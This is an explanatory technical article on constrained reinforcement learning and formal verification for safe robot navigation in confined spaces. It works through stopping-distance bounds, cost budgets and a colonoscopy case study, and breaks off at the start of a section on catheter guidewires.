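# Constrained reinforcement learning and formal verification for safe robot navigation in confined spaces

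## Tight spaces, learned controllers and four kinds of safety claim

Constrained reinforcement learning and formal verification are techniques for limiting the harm a robot can do when its controller is a neural network trained by trial and error. During training, constrained reinforcement learning improves the robot's performance of a task while keeping a separate count of harm, such as contacts with a wall, under a limit. Formal verification usually comes after training. A program either proves that the finished network never takes a certain action on any input in a stated set, or finds an input on which it does. Researchers have applied one or both techniques to endoscope tips, catheters, wheeled robots in corridors and machines that pass through narrow gaps, where a small steering mistake causes contact that can perforate a colon or break the robot.

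Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, point out that constrained training controls the expected risk over a whole run but guarantees nothing at any particular state. Researchers combine it with formal verification because a surgeon or factory operator wants to know about particular situations. The lack of guarantees is a bigger problem with neural networks than with simpler controllers. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), learned robot policies are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to settings unlike their training, and are vulnerable to inputs altered by an adversary.

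### What makes a space confined

A space is confined for a given robot when the clearance around the robot is of the same order as its stopping distance plus the error in its estimate of where the walls are. Width alone does not determine this, because a gap too narrow for a delivery robot can leave ample room for a capsule 14 mm across.

A robot that moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts after 0.1 s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.175 m to stop. It covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m during the delay, and braking from speed v at rate b takes a further v²/2b, here 0.125 m. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and at 1 m/s the robot needs 0.6 m in total.

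A more general form of this condition comes from Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, who proved it with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Let the robot accelerate at up to A, and let at most ε seconds pass between two of its decisions. It may then accelerate only while its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

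v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With A = 0, this is the sum above. With A = 1 m/s², the distance rises from 0.175 m to 0.235 m because the robot may accelerate throughout the delay. Any error in the measured position adds directly to the distance. If a slippery floor halves the braking strength, the robot with A = 0 needs 0.30 m.

The formula can also be solved for speed, which gives a speed limit for each clearance. For a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a control decision every 0.05 s, Mitsch and colleagues computed a limit of 1.48 m/s in a corridor with the nearest wall 1.25 m away, and 0.61 m/s in a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance. If the obstacles can move at up to 1 m/s, the doorway limit drops to 0.12 m/s. The guarantee also weakens, from ruling out collisions to ensuring only that the robot is standing still when one happens.

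Legged robots work with less room than that doorway. *Stop to Decide* (2026), a paper on quadruped inspection, describes an experiment by Liao and colleagues in which a robot 0.32 m wide walked through a corridor of 0.5 m, which leaves 9 cm on each side. With the reaction time and brakes of the first example, 9 cm permits about 0.34 m/s. A position error of 5 cm brings that down to 0.2 m/s, and an error of 9 cm leaves no permitted speed at all. (In a corridor this narrow, turning round on the spot may also be geometrically impossible, so a robot that stops in time can still be stuck.)

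The calculation is conservative because it assumes the robot might turn straight into the nearest wall. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that measures the distance from the obstacle to the arc the robot intends to drive, which allows the robot to run close alongside a wall. This version requires a controller that checks each arc before committing to it. A learned controller picks a new action at every step with no such check built in, so someone still has to show that it stays off the wall.

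Margins are even smaller in the air. The learned controller in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) flies a quadrotor through a tilted rectangular gap with 5 cm of clearance along the short sides. *Trajectory and Morphology Planning for Morphing Quadrotors in Ultra-Narrow Passages* (2026) tests a drone that folds to a width of 138 mm and is steered by a planner rather than a learned controller. In simulation, its success rate stayed high as the gap shrank from 500 mm to 200 mm, but fell to zero at 175 mm, even though the folded drone had about 18 mm free on each side.

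The endoscope is an unusual case under this definition. The simulated tip in the work of Corsi and colleagues advances at 3 mm/s, so it travels only 0.3 mm during a delay of 0.1 s, and its stopping distance hardly matters. The colon is confined because of the other term in the sum, since the controller receives sixteen brightness values from a camera image, none of which is a distance, and the wall it must avoid is soft and bends.

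### Policies, rewards and budgets

A policy is the function that turns what the robot observes into an action. In all the cases here, it is at least partly a neural network. The observation might be a few distance readings or a coarse camera image, and the action might be a steering command. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. At each step, the robot receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network over many episodes to increase the expected total reward.

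The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. The state includes everything that affects what happens next, but in a narrow passage the sensors may observe much less. The policy for flying through the tilted gap partly compensates by using a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next.

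Nothing so far concerns harm. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each contact, but then has to guess an exchange rate between contacts and progress. If the penalty is too small, the robot may learn that scraping along the wall is the quickest way through; if it is too large, the robot may learn to stay where it is. The constrained Markov decision process avoids the guess by keeping a second tally. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget d for the total. As Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it, the problem is to

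maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

R is the reward and C the cost for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. The discount factors γ and γ_c lie between 0 and 1 and make later steps count for less, and E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce. Most algorithms solve this problem with the Lagrangian method, which adds a weighted penalty for cost to the objective and adjusts the weight during training. The colonoscopy case uses this method.

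### What a budget promises about a single run

The limit applies to an average, but each patient undergoes a single procedure. How much the limit guarantees about that procedure depends heavily on the size of d.

Suppose that every contact costs 1, without discounting, and let N be the number of contacts in a run. N is 0 in a clean run and at least 1 in every other, so the average of N cannot be smaller than the share of runs with a contact. This is Markov's inequality in its simplest form:

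P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ d.

This inequality alone therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of touching the wall only if the budget d is 0.01 or less. A budget of 1 doesn't limit the chance of contact at all, because a policy that touches the wall exactly once on every run stays within that budget.

Published budgets can be very far from that. Corsi and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every time step that the endoscope tip spends against the wall, and they set the budget at 500 to balance safety against reward. This budget doesn't bound the chance of touching the wall, but it does limit long contact. With a budget of d, the chance of k or more contact steps is at most d/k, so no more than half of all runs can include 1,000 steps against the wall. The budget may be quite useful as a training signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the endoscope won't perforate the wall, and Corsi and colleagues use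 verification for the stricter requirements.

For budgets below 1, the inequality is exact when a run can incur the cost only once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a run that becomes unsafe stays unsafe and incurs a cost of 1 only on entry, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. If a run can include many contacts, the expected cost can exceed that probability. For example, a policy that touches the wall in one run out of a hundred, but then scrapes along it for 500 steps at a cost of 1 per step, has an expected cost of 5. That is 500 times a budget of 0.01, even though the chance of contact is the 1% the designer wanted.

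Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost limit can imply a limit on the probability of collision, but the two are not equivalent. Their method can train on the probability directly by requiring the robot to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

Discounting weakens a safety budget because late violations count for very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a contact at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a policy that is certain to hit the wall at that step, and touches nothing before or after, meets a budget of 0.01. Goodall and colleagues list this among the limitations of the whole framework, since a policy can lower its discounted cost by pushing violations far into the future.

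The average also has to be estimated from a sample of runs. A policy that touches the wall in 1% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 independent test runs without contact. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps violations small throughout training, up to a sampling error and the bias of the estimates. Their formula implies that estimating the collision probability to within one percentage point, with a 5% allowance for failure at each policy update, requires about 88,000 episodes per update, not counting any that may be needed to estimate the gradient (the direction in which to change the network).

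### What a verification query settles

A verifier treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and needs no runs. The user specifies a safety property as a precondition (a set of inputs) and a postcondition (what the output must satisfy for every input in that set). The verifier then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. It returns SAT ("satisfiable") if such an input exists, which means the property is violated, and UNSAT if none exists, which means the property holds.

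A toy policy shows the mechanics. Its inputs are the free distance to the front left, x₁, and to the front right, x₂, from a sensor with a range of 1 m. It computes the score

s = x₁ − x₂ + 20·max(0, x₂ − 0.95)

and steers left if s is positive, right otherwise. The part x₁ − x₂ is sensible and steers towards the open side. The last term is a quirk of the sort that training might leave behind where examples were scarce.

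The property to check is that the robot does not steer left when the left is nearly blocked and the right is open. The precondition is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.1 and 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, the postcondition is s ≤ 0, and the verifier searches that box for an input with s > 0. The max creates two cases. For x₂ up to 0.95, the last term is zero and s is at most 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the property holds. Above 0.95, the score becomes x₁ + 19x₂ − 19, which reaches its largest value in the box, 0.1, at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. This violates the postcondition, so the answer is SAT. The policy steers left at that input, even though there is a wall 10 cm away on the left and nothing within range on the right.

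The bad inputs fill only 1/190 of the box, so a hundred random tests would probably miss them all. Manganaris and colleagues similarly distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a counterexample without covering every case. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

If we shrink the precondition slightly, to x₂ between 0.5 and 0.99, the largest score in the box is −0.09 and the answer is UNSAT, so the property holds for the same policy. But many range sensors return their maximum value whenever nothing is in range. On a robot with such a sensor, the excluded input x₂ = 1 would occur constantly, and the proof would be correct but nearly worthless. Choosing the precondition takes a good part of the judgement in verification.

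The toy example has one max unit and two regimes. A real network can have hundreds of these units, each of which may double the number of regimes. The wheeled robot case shows how verifiers handle this growth.

### Four scopes of a safety claim

The eight cases below differ most in the scope of their safety claims. Each claim covers one of four things: an average over training episodes, the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs, the trajectories of a model, or the physical robot. This order reflects how close a claim comes to the robot's actual behavior, not how strong the evidence is. Ten successful hardware runs test the physical robot but are still weak evidence of safety, while a proof about a network's outputs can be sound without covering the robot's motion.

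An expected-cost limit is a claim about an average over training episodes. It covers the closed loop, because each episode includes the policy, the robot's motion and its sensors, at least as simulated. But the average weights situations by how often they occur, so a sharp bend that appears in one episode out of a thousand barely changes it, whatever the robot does there. The average also depends on the starting positions and surroundings used in training, so it is different for a different colon or corridor.

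An UNSAT answer is a claim about the network's outputs that holds even for rare inputs, but it doesn't cover how the robot moves over time. In the toy example, the property applies once the wall is within 0.1 m, but a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs 0.175 m to stop. The network could satisfy the property everywhere and the robot could still hit the wall, because the correct decision came too late. Sensor error can also make the property irrelevant. If the wall is at 0.1 m and the sensor returns 0.3 m, the input lies outside the precondition and the property does not apply.

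Closing these gaps requires a claim about trajectories. The proof of such a claim combines the controller with equations for the robot's motion and sensing, and covers every run they allow. Mitsch and colleagues proved a claim of this kind for a controller made of explicit rules. Their proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Here the invariant is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds the braking distance v²/2b. Braking preserves it. The rules permit acceleration only when the longer formula holds, which ensures there is room to speed up for ε seconds and brake afterwards. The invariant therefore still holds after any number of decisions, and the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. A neural network has no explicit rules of this kind on which to base a proof. One option is to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the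 robot could get into from a given set of starting states, and check that it stays clear of the walls. Such sets are usually over-estimates, so the check can fail even when the robot is safe.

A proof about a model does not by itself establish that the physical robot is safe. Mitsch and colleagues write that verification can show that a model has no bugs, but it "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". They therefore use a monitor that runs on the robot, compares each sensor sample with what the model allows after the previous one, and triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping when a sample does not fit the model. Testing is the other source of evidence, but small samples limit what it can show. The folding drone was tested in five simulated runs at each gap width, and even five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 45%.

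A paper's theory and hardware experiments can also support each other less than a reader might assume. Mestres and colleagues transferred their trained policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that the implementation used in these experiments does not meet some of their theorems' assumptions. The flights are therefore evidence about the drone, while the theorems hold for a somewhat different algorithm from the one that trained it.

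## An endoscope tip in a simulated colon: constrained training, then selection by proof

Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 neural networks to steer an endoscope tip through a simulated colon, some with a limit on wall contact and some without. They kept the best 300 of each kind and used a verifier to find any that never steer towards a nearby wall in four kinds of camera image. Three networks passed, all trained with the limit. Each network has only sixteen inputs and five outputs, so we can work out exactly which situations the proofs cover and which dangerous ones they miss.

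### Sixteen brightness values and five actions

The simulated colons come from CT scans, and their walls deform when the tip presses on them. The tip is a rigid capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide, with a camera at the front. This model follows *Colonoscopy Navigation using End-to-End Deep Visuomotor Control* (Pore, Finocchiaro and colleagues, 2022), which left out the tether behind the tip because the tether's many contacts with the wall could make the simulation unstable. Without a tether, the capsule can't loop, so the simulation omits an important source of harm. Looping happens when more of the endoscope goes in but the tip doesn't advance. Corsi and colleagues explain that it is the most frequent cause of pain in colonoscopy and also raises the risk of perforation.

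The controller divides each camera image into a 4 × 4 grid and averages the brightness in each square. The resulting sixteen numbers, each between 0 and 1, are the network's only inputs. Corsi and colleagues chose such a coarse image partly because verification takes a great deal of computation when inputs are large. The network has one output for each of five actions: turn up, down, left or right, or go straight on. The speed is fixed at 3 mm/s.

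The stated turning speed is 0.017 rad/s, or about one degree per second. Moving at 3 mm/s, the tip would turn on a circle with a radius of 176 mm and need 92 seconds and 28 cm of travel to round a right-angle bend. The colon models of Pore and colleagues average 5 cm across and some contain bends sharper than 90°, yet the trained policies reached the end of every one. The tip may turn one degree per control step, with many steps per second, but this isn't stated in the paper.

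The reward is 10 for reaching the end of the colon, −0.01 for a step in contact with the wall, and otherwise −0.001 times the remaining distance. The paper's text describes the distance penalty as added to the contact penalty, but the formula applies only one of them at each step. As printed, the formula penalises contact less than free movement whenever the remaining distance is more than 10, in whatever unit the simulator uses. If the code follows the formula, the reward alone would favour wall contact for most of the route, and only a separate cost could discourage it.

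### A price on contact that adjusts itself

The constrained networks have such a cost, which counts the steps in contact with the wall. Let J_R be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C its expected total cost and d the budget. The aim is to maximise J_R while keeping J_C ≤ d. The Lagrangian method combines the two quantities using a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

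To see why this works, fix a policy and look for the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so raising λ cannot reduce L. The minimum is at λ = 0, where L equals the ordinary reward. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and L falls without limit as λ grows. The problem

max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)]

therefore gives every over-budget policy a score of minus infinity and ranks the others by reward, which is the original constrained problem. (Corsi and colleagues print the minimum over policies and the maximum over λ. That order is correct for −L, but with L as written here it would look for the lowest reward.)

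A training program can't send λ to infinity, so it moves λ in small steps. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), and a step of size α down that slope gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

If α is 0.0001, λ is 0.02 and the latest batch of episodes averages 800 contact steps against a budget of 500, the update adds 0.03 and λ rises to 0.05. If the next batch averages 400 steps, λ drops to 0.04. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the reward minus a penalty of λ for each contact step. Training thus finds a penalty that enforces the budget set by the designer.

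The update lowers the penalty weight whenever the average cost is under the limit, which weakens the policy's incentive to avoid the wall. If training settles at a positive weight, the average cost must therefore equal the limit. The policy can also exceed the limit before the weight has risen enough, which is harmless in a simulator but would not be in a patient. For neural networks, there is no general guarantee that the policy and the weight will settle. In this case, though, the constrained version's mean cost over ten training runs with different random seeds was below the limit after about 300 episodes, while the unconstrained version's stayed above it.

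The policy updates themselves come from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then improves the policy on that batch. The danger is that a large change makes the batch unrepresentative, because the new policy would have visited different places. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning*, write out the objective that prevents this:

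E[min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)].

Here ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. The clip function confines ρ to a range around 1. With ε = 0.2, the value Tan and colleagues use, the objective gains nothing from raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20%, or from lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage by more than 20%. The combined method, PPO-Lagrangian, computes the advantage from the reward minus λ times the cost. PPO makes training more stable, but its limit on policy changes doesn't depend on how much harm the policy does.

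### Five hundred steps against the wall

A budget of 500 limits long contact but not the chance of touching the wall, as Markov's inequality showed. Pore and colleagues used training episodes of 10,000 steps in their earlier work on these colon models. If Corsi and colleagues kept that length, the budget allows contact during 5% of an episode.

The count also treats all contact alike. A light touch and a hard push both cost 1 per step, and a single collision can use up a large part of the budget if the capsule stays where it is. As a compromise with the reward, the number 500 has no clinical meaning either. (Limits on force, which come closer to measuring damage, appear in the next case.)

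### Four properties and six hundred networks

The verifier checks particular images instead of averages. The image has sixteen squares, numbered x₀ to x₁₅ from the upper left to the lower right. The property for the upper wall is that the network doesn't choose "up" if x₀ to x₃ all lie between 0.8 and 1 and the other twelve values all lie between 0 and 0.6. A bright top row suggests a wall close above because the lamp sits on the capsule. The other properties are the same for the bottom row, the left column and the right column, each with its own direction.

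Each property rules out one action and leaves the other four open, because Corsi and colleagues wanted to exclude the most harmful action without dictating a manoeuvre. The proof concerns the action that the network selects, normally the one with the highest output. PPO trains policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by the outputs, so even an action with a low output can occur. The guarantee therefore requires the finished controller to always take the action with the highest output.

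The researchers trained all 5,000 networks, each from a different random starting point, on the hardest of four colon models. For each method, they selected the best 300 networks according to how often each reached the end in 100 consecutive trials and how rarely it hit the wall. VeriNet, a verification program, then checked each selected network against each property by searching for an image that would make the network violate it. The table gives the number of networks for which VeriNet found such an image.

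| Property | PPO, violations out of 300 | PPO-Lagrangian, violations out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Top bright: do not turn up | 300 | 221 |
| Bottom bright: do not turn down | 246 | 198 |
| Left bright: do not turn left | 80 | 53 |
| Right bright: do not turn right | 167 | 161 |
| **Networks that satisfy all four** | **0** | **3** |

Both methods reached the end of all four colons in every reported trial, so navigation tests alone would not have revealed that every PPO network can turn upwards into a bright upper wall.

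### Three passes are weak evidence, but the counts are stronger

The result of three against zero is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that the two methods were equally good and that three networks out of the 600 happened to pass. The probability that all three would be on the constrained side is

(300 × 299 × 298)/(600 × 599 × 598) ≈ 0.12.

A result this favourable to constrained training would occur about once in eight such experiments even if the constraint made no difference.

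The rows for the individual properties use far more of the data. No PPO network satisfies the property for the top edge, while 79 constrained networks do. If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as the 48 networks on the bottom edge would be extremely unlikely, one as large as the 27 on the left would occur a little under 1% of the time, and one as large as the 6 on the right would occur more than half the time. (These calculations treat the networks as independent, which is reasonable given their random starts, though they all trained on the same colon.) Training with the budget reduced total violations from 793 to 633, but the improvement was uneven across the properties, and the average constrained network still violates about two of the four.

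The large differences among the four properties are surprising, because the properties are the same rule turned through 90 degrees. Corsi and colleagues suggest that bright upper walls were rare in the PPO networks' training, so the networks never learned how to respond to them. This explanation is consistent with training on a single colon, which bends more in some directions than in others. Training on mirrored or rotated copies of the colon would test it.

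In the constrained column, only three networks satisfy all four properties, whereas the pass rates would predict about ten if the properties were independent. One possible reason is that many networks are biased towards one direction. A network that turns upward too readily will seldom turn towards a bright wall on any other side, so it passes three properties easily and fails the fourth. If so, the counts partly measure these biases, and a network can do well on one property without having learned anything about walls.

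The counts also don't show how bad a violation is. A network that errs on one unusual image and a network that turns towards every bright wall both count as a single SAT. Corsi and colleagues describe a PPO network that acts safely on one image but turns towards the wall when one of the sixteen values changes by 0.18. They regard this change as insignificant, but each value is an average over a whole square of the image, and 0.18 equals about 46 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. A wet reflection or a shadow could plausibly cause such a change.

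### Dangerous images that no property covers

Even for the three networks that passed, the proofs apply only when the image meets one of the preconditions, each of which requires twelve squares to be dark. When the capsule faces a wall squarely from close up, every square is bright, so the proofs don't restrict which action the network chooses. This is probably the most dangerous view the camera can have. The proofs also don't cover a capsule heading into a wall diagonally, when the top row and the left column are both bright.

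The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 excludes many less extreme images. If half of a square shows bright wall at 0.9 and the other half shows dark passage at 0.4, its average is 0.65, which counts as neither bright nor dark. A single such square puts the image outside all four properties. These squares should be common because nothing aligns the boundary between a near wall and the open passage with the grid.

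Together, the four preconditions cover about 14 millionths of the space of possible inputs. Real images aren't spread evenly over that space, so the share of images in a typical run that meet a precondition would be a better measure, but the paper doesn't report it. Raising the upper limit for dark squares from 0.6 to 0.8 would close the gap between bright and dark, and VeriNet could check the larger sets in the same way. But each network would then have to avoid violations on more inputs, and perhaps none of the three would pass.

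### Brightness as a stand-in for distance

The properties also depend on the assumption that bright surfaces are near and dark surfaces are far. This is reasonable in a clean colon with a steady lamp. Light from a small lamp falls off with the square of the distance, so a patch of wall with a brightness of 0.9 at 10 mm has a brightness of 0.6 at about 12 mm (ignoring the angle of the surface and light that bounces around the colon).

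The relation between brightness and distance breaks when anything else changes the light. If the lamp dims by a third, or a film of dark fluid absorbs a third of the light, the wall at 10 mm has a brightness of 0.6 and counts as dark under the safety property. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid that wall. Automatic exposure could have a similar effect by darkening the whole picture as the camera nears the wall.

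Averaging can hide small obstacles. A polyp that fills a fifth of a square at a brightness of 0.95, against a background of 0.4, raises the average only to 0.51. Conversely, a shiny fold far away can look like a near wall. Corsi and colleagues include varying illumination, fluids, polyps and movements of the colon in their plans for future study. Movement is difficult for this controller in particular because its sixteen numbers describe a single moment, so a wall that is closing in looks the same as one that is standing still.

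Other researchers have found that images need more interpretation before they are useful for steering. Gao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data*, show two positions from which the open passage appears equally far from the centre of the image, although in one the robot is much closer to the wall. A reward based only on the image would be the same for both. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ColoACT*, built a small robot that drives itself through pig colons outside the body, and their tests give an idea of how much added interpretation can help. A policy that used only the colour image completed 35.4% of runs through straight sections. The rate rose to 58.3% when the policy also received a depth map, and to 85.4% with a further map that highlights the ridges of the folds.

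A separate network computed the depth map from the same camera image, so the policy had no new camera data but used the same information better as geometry. Sixteen brightness averages contain far less detail than the full image, and the colour-only policy failed in most runs even with the full image. The comparison isn't direct, because Hu and colleagues trained on human demonstrations and used a different robot, but it gives little reason to expect coarse brightness to be enough in real tissue.

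### A capsule that cannot stop

A policy that always goes straight satisfies all four properties, because it never turns towards a bright edge, but it drives into the wall at the first bend. Proving the properties therefore doesn't show that a policy can navigate a colon. The three selected networks clearly can, since Corsi and colleagues report that their method reached the end of every colon, but this ability comes from training and testing.

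The capsule has no stop action, and if the stated turning speed is correct, it can't turn away from a wall straight ahead in time either. At that speed, with a wall 30 mm in front, it can turn about ten degrees and move 2.5 mm sideways in the ten seconds before contact, so every policy would hit a flat wall from this position. If the true turning rate is one degree per control step, the capsule might be able to steer clear, but showing this would require a claim about its movement over time, which none of the four properties covers.

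In the earlier system, by Pore and colleagues, the capsule moved forward at 10 mm/s only while a separate program detected the open passage in the image. Otherwise, it stopped and turned on the spot to search. Gao and colleagues use a similar rule, with a forward speed of 1 mm/s. Corsi and colleagues removed the detector because it is unreliable in bends and poor lighting, but this also removed the rule for stopping. Their framework could easily include a stop action as a sixth output, with a fifth property requiring the network to choose it when all sixteen squares are bright.

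The route lengths also suggest that the selected policy stays close to walls. Corsi and colleagues divide the distance travelled by the length of the colon's centreline, and one of the three networks that passed verification scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the four colons. A tip can only take a route shorter than the centreline by cutting the inside of bends. On the three harder colons, this network took shorter routes than both the unconstrained policy and an older policy rewarded for staying centred. The researchers treat short routes as a sign of efficiency, but we would also expect them from a policy that has learned to pass close to the inner wall under a constraint that allows some contact.

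### Simulated perforations and real ones

Tan and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, put the rate of perforation in conventional endoscopy at 0.1% to 0.3%. Neither of Corsi and colleagues' measures can be compared with this figure. One counts steps with wall contact, not injuries, and endoscopists themselves sometimes push against the wall to get round a bend. The other is whether the verifier returns UNSAT, which doesn't give a rate of injury.

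Pore and colleagues count a simulated perforation when the colon wall is pushed out by more than 3 cm, a threshold they derive from how far tissue stretches and from the 5 cm average diameter of their simulated colons. A policy trained on the simplest colon averaged 0.5 perforations on that colon and between 3.3 and 5 on the others. Twenty experienced endoscopists, steering the same simulated tip with a joystick, had more than the policy. Real endoscopists perforate a colon in at most a few procedures per thousand, so the simulated events can't correspond to real perforations, but they can still be used to compare controllers in the same simulator.

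A direct comparison with the clinical perforation rate would need many trials. Zero perforations in about 1,000 independent runs would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs, again with no perforations. A simulator makes this many runs practical, but they would be valid evidence only if the simulated wall tore when a real one would.

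### Learned endoscopes after 2023

Work on learned navigation has since moved towards better vision and physical robots, and away from proof. Tan and colleagues keep reinforcement learning but let a human expert take over during training when the policy gets stuck or acts unsafely. The policy receives a penalty when the expert first steps in, and an extra term in the objective rewards it for imitating the expert's actions. In simulation, this led to fewer collisions than plain PPO in every segment of the colon. Their safety score equals 1 minus a weighted share of measurements with a collision or less than 5 mm of clearance, and they treat 0.90 as the threshold for an especially secure procedure. If a collision also counts as low clearance, a policy could collide in one in ten measurements and still reach that threshold.

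Gao and colleagues compared their method with the constrained method of Corsi and colleagues, again in simulation. They report a navigation safety score of 0.94 for their method and 0.59 for the constrained one. These scores are hard to interpret because the printed formula subtracts 0.4 times the route's length relative to the centreline. A robot that travels the whole centreline could score at most 0.6 even without a collision, so the published scores must come from a different version of the formula. Gao and colleagues have built a physical prototype but have not yet run the policy on it.

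Several groups have gone further with hardware. Nguyen, Hwang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to produce a robotic colonoscope's motor signals (*An End-to-End Learning-Based Control Signal Prediction for Autonomous Robotic Colonoscopy*), and the project page *Control Signal Based Deep Learning for Autonomous Robotic Colonoscopy* lists a study in a live pig. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) steer a swallowable capsule in the stomach using the coordinates of a few anatomical landmarks (*Anatomical Landmark-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Gastric Navigation*). According to *StenoVLA-3D* (Tabassum, Huang and colleagues, 2026), related work by the same group transferred a policy from simulation to tissue outside the body.

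Tabassum and colleagues use a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in images and instructions and produces both text and movements. It steered a physical endoscope through narrowed sections of artificial organs and succeeded in 28 of 36 trials in the colon. To succeed, the model had to get through without touching polyps and write a correct report. The colon score fell from 77.8% to 50.0% when the surface texture differed from that in training, and to 63.9% when the wall was deformed. (The paper describes these scores as physical trials in one place and as prerecorded sequences in another.) Each decision takes almost 29 seconds, which is workable only because the endoscope can wait. The capsule of Corsi and colleagues would travel 86 mm in that time. The model also writes out a safety constraint before each action, but this is text it has learned to predict, and nothing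 checks the action against it.

The most realistic evidence for the colon comes from Hu and colleagues, whose robot learned from 214 drives by human operators and was then tested in four pig colons not used in training. With its full image processing, it completed 41 of 48 runs through straight sections and 29 of 40 through curved ones. It completed 7 of 10 right-angle turns, but only 3 of 10 routes with three bends in a row. Hu and colleagues chose imitation over reinforcement learning partly because simulators poorly reproduce the contact between a robot and soft tissue. That criticism applies to the simulated colon in which Corsi and colleagues trained and tested their networks.

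None of the studies by Tan, Gao, Hu or Tabassum and their colleagues reports formal verification. That is unsurprising for a vision-language-action model with about two billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues' policy has only four inputs and two small hidden layers, so it should be at least as easy to verify as the sixteen-input networks. Its inputs come from a much larger network that estimates depth, so a proof about the policy would depend on those estimates being right. Corsi and colleagues make the same assumption about brightness, although estimated depth is probably a better guide to where the wall is.

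The physical trials have the opposite weakness, because they show a robot getting through real tissue but don't measure its effect on the colon wall. Hu and colleagues' robot has an emergency stop button but no force sensor, so a run would count as a success if the robot reached the end, even if it had pressed dangerously hard on the colon. Hu and colleagues plan to add force sensing before testing in live animals.

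## Catheters and soft tissue: limiting force where contact cannot be avoided

A guidewire is a thin wire that a doctor pushes through an artery from outside the body, and a hollow catheter slides over it. The wire gets around bends by pressing against the vessel wall, so it touches the wall in careful and careless runs alike. Counting contacts, as Corsi and colleagues did in the colon, would hardly distinguish the two. In a vessel, the cost function has to measure how hard the wire presses or how far the tissue stretches.

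### Costs for force and stretch

If F is the contact force at a time step and F₀ is a threshold, the simplest replacement for a contact count is

C = max(0, F − F₀).

The cost is zero for gentle contact and grows with any force above the threshold. A cost for strain, the stretch of the tissue relative to its resting length, works the same way. The 3 cm threshold for simulated colon perforations was also based on stretch.

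This cost adds up over a run, so one step at 1 N above the threshold counts the same as a hundred steps at 0.01 N above it. But tissue that tears at a certain force may tear in the first case and not in the second. An alternative is to assign a cost of 1 the first time the force exceeds a limit and no cost after that, so that the expected cost equals the probability of exceeding the limit. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) uses a similar standard, though not on tissue, counting an insertion as successful only if the force stays under the limit at every simulation step.

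A budget on that probability would have to be very small, which makes the Lagrangian method harder to use. If the budget is zero, the method's penalty weight can never fall, because the cost can't be negative. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) warns that training can become numerically unstable when the budget is close to zero. Fixed penalties avoid this problem but set no explicit limit. Of the two catheter studies below, one used a fixed penalty on force and the other only measured force.

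### Guidewires in simulated and printed arteries

Both studies concern mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. The doctor guides a catheter from the groin to the neck, then passes much finer devices through it to the clot.

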